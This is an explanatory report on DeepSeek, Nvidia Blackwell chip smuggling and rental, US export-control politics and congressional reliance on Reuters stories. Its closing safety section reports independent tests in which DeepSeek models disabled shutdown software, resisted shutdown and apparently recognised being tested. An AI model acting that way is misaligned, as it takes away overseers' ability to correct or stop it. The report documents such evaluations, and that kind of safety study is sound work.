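The fingerprint would be the same whether a chip was in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia, so the only evidence of location is the official's statement, which was qualified with "likely", and The Information's account of smuggling. V4-Flash and V4-Pro match different types of Blackwell, so DeepSeek may have used two clusters, possibly in different countries.

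Smuggling on the necessary scale is possible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) looks for evidence of it in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made, so a server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in China's figures as Taiwanese but is missing from Taiwan's exports to China. China's figures show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan's do. Ordinary servers make up some of the gap, but shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests that many of these servers contain expensive AI chips.

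Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, but by December 2026 he had admitted in Senate testimony that smuggling was happening. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) examined this change. The admission makes The Information's story easier to believe than it was when Nvidia called it far-fetched, but it concerned smuggling in general and does not tie any of it to DeepSeek.

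Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) puts the share from overseas data centres alone at about 30%. If both estimates are roughly right, Chinese companies get more computing power from rented chips than from smuggled ones. That is a reason not to assume smuggling whenever a Chinese model appears to have used Blackwells, though the official's claim was about DeepSeek specifically and these estimates cover China as a whole.

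Moonshot's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a lab used Nvidia chips abroad or inside China. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in summer 2026 that the company had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chinese financing documents, which Bloomberg reported in November, indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Its Kimi K3 model matches Blackwell, as V4 does, but it would match wherever the chips were located.

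The location matters because US rules at the time mostly controlled where a chip went rather than who used it. If the Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, someone almost certainly broke US export rules, since exporting Blackwells to China required a licence and nobody has reported one. The violator might have been a smuggler or a middleman as well as DeepSeek, and the official did not say who supplied the chips.

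If DeepSeek rented the chips abroad, there may have been no violation. Grunewald writes that such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Stephen Wu, a fund manager quoted by China Money Network, gave the example of chips in Johor, Malaysia, that comply fully with the rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". In June 2025, Reuters listed two exceptions, which apply when the customer is on a US trade blacklist or when the exporter knows that the chips are helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on a blacklist at the time.

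Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. The V4 preview came out almost seven months earlier.

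## How did the reporting affect Western views of the US–China AI race?

Members of Congress drew much of their public case against DeepSeek from Reuters' stories, but the stories had less visible effect on what the US government did. Officials held back a planned blacklisting of DeepSeek to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. They tightened the rules on overseas data centres only in November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia.

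### Two accounts of DeepSeek's success

In early 2025, Reuters mostly described DeepSeek as an efficient Chinese lab that had caught up despite the American embargo on advanced chips. Its February investigation credited DeepSeek with a "cut-price AI reasoning model that outperformed many Western competitors". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN relayed this wording in *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model* (2025).

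The other account came from US officials. In June 2025 Reuters reported growing scepticism in Washington about DeepSeek, whose abilities "may have been exaggerated and relied heavily on US technology". In February Reuters had stated as fact that DeepSeek's model outperformed its rivals, but in the June story, which the Taipei Times carried, it wrote that the company was "claiming" to match or beat the American leaders.

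Reuters continued to give its first account, writing again in January 2026 that DeepSeek's models rivalled some of the best American ones and had taken far less computing power to develop. In an April story, it reported both American accusations of theft and "China's growing autonomy" in AI.

The two accounts are compatible, because DeepSeek could be unusually efficient and still depend on American hardware. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports both. It said the innovations were real, since American universities had already reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. It also said the fall in costs fit a long trend and was surprising only because a Chinese lab had achieved it. But it attributed much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the first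 export controls, which let Nvidia sell China nearly top-grade chips for a year. It is less clear whether DeepSeek could have done as well without American hardware, and the Blackwell pattern in V4's weights suggests that it still preferred to use American chips.

### The military and surveillance allegations

The State Department official's most serious claim in June 2025 was that DeepSeek had "willingly" helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, a Chinese army hospital can download a model without DeepSeek knowing, just as an American university can, so military use alone doesn't show that DeepSeek willingly helped. The official said the support went beyond public access to the models and included technology services for research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

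The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and organisations linked to the defence industry. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the count is right, a mention could be anything from a contract with DeepSeek to a tender for software that can run its models.

The official's claim that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus had even less support. It is plausible, because Chinese law requires companies to give the government data on request, but Reuters published no evidence that DeepSeek had done so. The company did not answer questions about its privacy practices.

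Other research supports part of the military claim. Two American research groups, the Jamestown Foundation and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported in 2025 that PLA bodies had begun using DeepSeek's models, including in military hospitals and defence mobilisation planning. Jamestown also reported that police forces were building the models into surveillance systems. This is good evidence that the Chinese state uses DeepSeek's models. But anyone can use them for free, so it is only weak evidence that the company helped.

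### Moolenaar's letter about Nvidia

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, relied on those two groups in a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He wrote that Nvidia's own records showed its staff had helped DeepSeek train models much more efficiently, but he did not call this illegal. The records covered 2024, when there was no public indication that DeepSeek was a military contractor and Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer.

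The lines that Moolenaar quotes don't show how much Nvidia contributed. One credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and another notes that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. Both also appear in DeepSeek's public V3 paper, where the researchers describe their own work, so Nvidia's staff may have copied them. The full records may contain stronger evidence. An earlier Reuters story also mentioned DeepSeek's close work with Nvidia's engineers, so some help is likely.

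Moolenaar mainly wanted to limit sales of the H200. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military users, and Moolenaar argued that Nvidia could hardly promise this if it had misjudged DeepSeek. The PLA was using DeepSeek's models, but Moolenaar offered no evidence that it was using Nvidia's chips. If military use of a published model counts as military use of the chips that trained it, no lab that publishes its weights could qualify to buy the chips.

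The letter also asked for restrictions on Chinese AI models in the United States. Moolenaar cited the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, though CrowdStrike could not establish why.

Reuters reported the letter the day it was sent, in a story The Standard published as *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology.

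### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Reuters published the Blackwell story in February 2026, during a debate in Washington over selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang supported selling advanced chips to China, arguing that this would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Reuters summarised their argument but quoted neither man on the DeepSeek allegation.

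Reuters quoted two opponents of selling H200s to China, both of whom had worked on the National Security Council under President Biden. Chris McGuire argued that a company that ignored the ban on Blackwells could not be expected to obey a condition that kept H200s away from the military. Saif Khan said that if DeepSeek had to rely on smuggled chips, China must be making far too few of its own, and H200s would be a "lifeline".

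McGuire and Khan went further than the official, who had refused to say how DeepSeek got the chips. McGuire called the conduct a brazen violation, and Khan described the chips as smuggled.

Sacks and Huang could agree with Khan about the shortage and still want to sell Nvidia chips to China, because a lab that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy what it can from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its chips. Nvidia told Reuters in June 2025 that it was effectively out of China's data centre market, leaving it to competitors such as Huawei.

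The main question is whether American sales would slow Huawei down, and there are reasons to doubt it. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Reuters' December 2025 investigation of China's chipmaking effort described a state-backed project in Shenzhen that had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates this technology, worked on it. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. A government willing to pay for such a project will probably support Huawei regardless of what Nvidia is allowed to sell.

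### Who used Reuters' stories?

There seems to be no opinion survey that measures how these stories affected public views of DeepSeek. The clearest evidence of influence comes from congressional letters that cite or quote them:

- February 2025: Senator Ted Budd (2025) wrote to the Pentagon about DeepSeek on work devices and cited a January Reuters story about a White House review of the app.
- August 2025: a U.S. Senate (2025) letter to Lutnick quoted the State Department official's words about military support, which it credited to "recent reporting".
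- December 2025: Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek and 16 other companies to its list of Chinese military companies.
- Undated: members of the U.S. House of Representatives cited a December 2025 Reuters exclusive in a letter about Nvidia's chip sales.

Reuters' reporting mattered most to the December request. The background notes in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion* (2025) give specific evidence against several of the companies. For the robot maker Unitree, they describe a military exercise in which Chinese troops used its armed robot dog. For DeepSeek, they give only what the State Department official told Reuters, and they omit that Reuters could not verify the procurement records. Congress was repeating the official's claims to the Pentagon as a reason to act, with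 no new public evidence.

But many of these lawmakers had made up their minds before the official spoke to Reuters. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025) shows that on 30 January 2025, more than four months earlier, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the White House to consider tighter chip controls because of DeepSeek. The footnotes to Moolenaar's 2026 letter cite think tanks, CrowdStrike and the committee's own report, but not Reuters. Reuters' stories probably gave existing critics of DeepSeek better arguments more often than they created new critics.

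The June 2025 claims also became stronger as they were repeated. The official had said only that DeepSeek "sought" to evade export controls, and Reuters kept that wording in an August story carried by BusinessWorld. By December, in the Reuters text behind ARY News' *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to list of firms*, the official's claim had become that DeepSeek "evaded" the controls. The change had some basis, because the official had also spoken of workarounds and large volumes of H100s, but it presented an attempt as a success. The House committee's notes kept "sought", even though they argued for action against DeepSeek. In August, the senators had attributed the claims to "U.S. officials" rather than to one official.

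### What Washington did

On 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released its V4 preview, the State Department sent American embassies and consulates a cable about distillation. Reuters saw the cable, so this story is better sourced than those that rely on an unnamed official. GMA Network's *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, which republishes Reuters' text, reports that the department told diplomats to warn foreign governments about models distilled from American ones. In the cable, the department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and claimed that distilled models do well on selected benchmarks without matching the full performance of the originals.

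The cable is strong evidence of what the US government wanted other countries to believe, but much weaker evidence that distillation explains DeepSeek's results. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, but both compete with DeepSeek. China's embassy had called the White House's version "baseless allegations". A Fudan University commentary cited Reuters' exclusive and described the dispute as a sign that future American controls would target models and algorithms more directly.

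In June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of several US government departments had approved DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025 for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies would then have needed a licence to supply them, which the government would probably have refused, but Commerce never published the additions. *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. One of them and several others said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions.

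The public record fits their account. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that the list had gained no entries since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The committee's approval also shows that the official who spoke to Reuters in 2025 was not the only one who considered DeepSeek a security risk, though the committee has not published its evidence.

The government did act in November 2026, but for other reasons. Huang had resigned from Nvidia during a board investigation into his past relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Unnamed US officials had linked the executive to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denied. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would need a licence, to stop Chinese developers from using the chips remotely,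 according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Reuters had pointed out in June that the bureau was not enforcing an older rule on global chip exports, but the scandal is a much more likely reason for the timing.

A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six suspected affiliates, but not DeepSeek, on the Entity List. American investigators had spent more than a year examining whether Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that "commerce has the pen". This supports the claim Reuters' unnamed sources made in June that Commerce was holding up listings other departments wanted.

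The Blackwell story did not stop H200 sales either. Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China were highest in the quarter that ended eight months after the story.

### Other Chinese labs

American suspicion extended beyond DeepSeek. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and in October its deputy secretary reportedly told Congress that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on it too. The list carries no formal sanctions, but it serves as a warning to suppliers and government agencies about dealing with the companies on it.

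The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, as they were in early 2025, when CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to American ones from mid-2024. Chinese labs compete more successfully on price and openness. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic, with models that customers can run and modify themselves. American companies have reason to be interested in cheaper models. *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wright, 2026) cites a report that the consulting firm Accenture had told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Anthropic's Claude.

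Some people in Washington now treat widespread use of AI as a separate contest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress, argues that cheap open models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots, which then produce data for improving the models. Senator Tom Cotton cited the paper in a July 2026 letter, where he conceded that price may matter more than raw capability for many uses but argued that America could keep its lead at the frontier. This concern fits Reuters' first account of DeepSeek better than its second, since a lab whose abilities were mostly exaggerated would be much less of a threat.

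### Safety and the limits of the race

The United States and China also held talks on AI safety in September 2026, and Chinese groups have begun to publish tests of Chinese models. In October, Reuters reported on tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash-1017 model acting as an agent. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. It disabled the software in 2% of tests when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

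According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), which carried Reuters' story, Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the same public interface as any customer. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, but it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it could behave differently in normal use. Fangcun said the model was the most used on the platform OpenRouter in the week after its release, which gives developers reason to care about the results.

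DeepSeek paid for a separate test of V4 Pro by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, and agreed not to review or block the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators but resisted shutdown in some tests. Concordia found the August version much safer than the April preview. It also warned that skilled attackers could get around the safeguards, which is a particular problem for a model that anyone can download and change.

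On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on when it would withhold a model's weights. It said it would test every model intended for download without the protections that surround its online service, for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each danger:

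- L1: the model is less capable than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after ordinary safety tests.
- L2: it equals or beats the best open-weight model but not the frontier models available only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, and an internal ethics committee must approve the release.
- L3: it equals or beats those frontier models. DeepSeek will release the weights only if the analysis shows an adequate margin of safety, which it records internally.

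DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights, and most of its models might pass the policy's rules. But the rules become stricter as DeepSeek catches up with the American labs, so a DeepSeek model that matched theirs might be the first that nobody else could download. It isn't clear that the policy is in force. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, but gave no reason.
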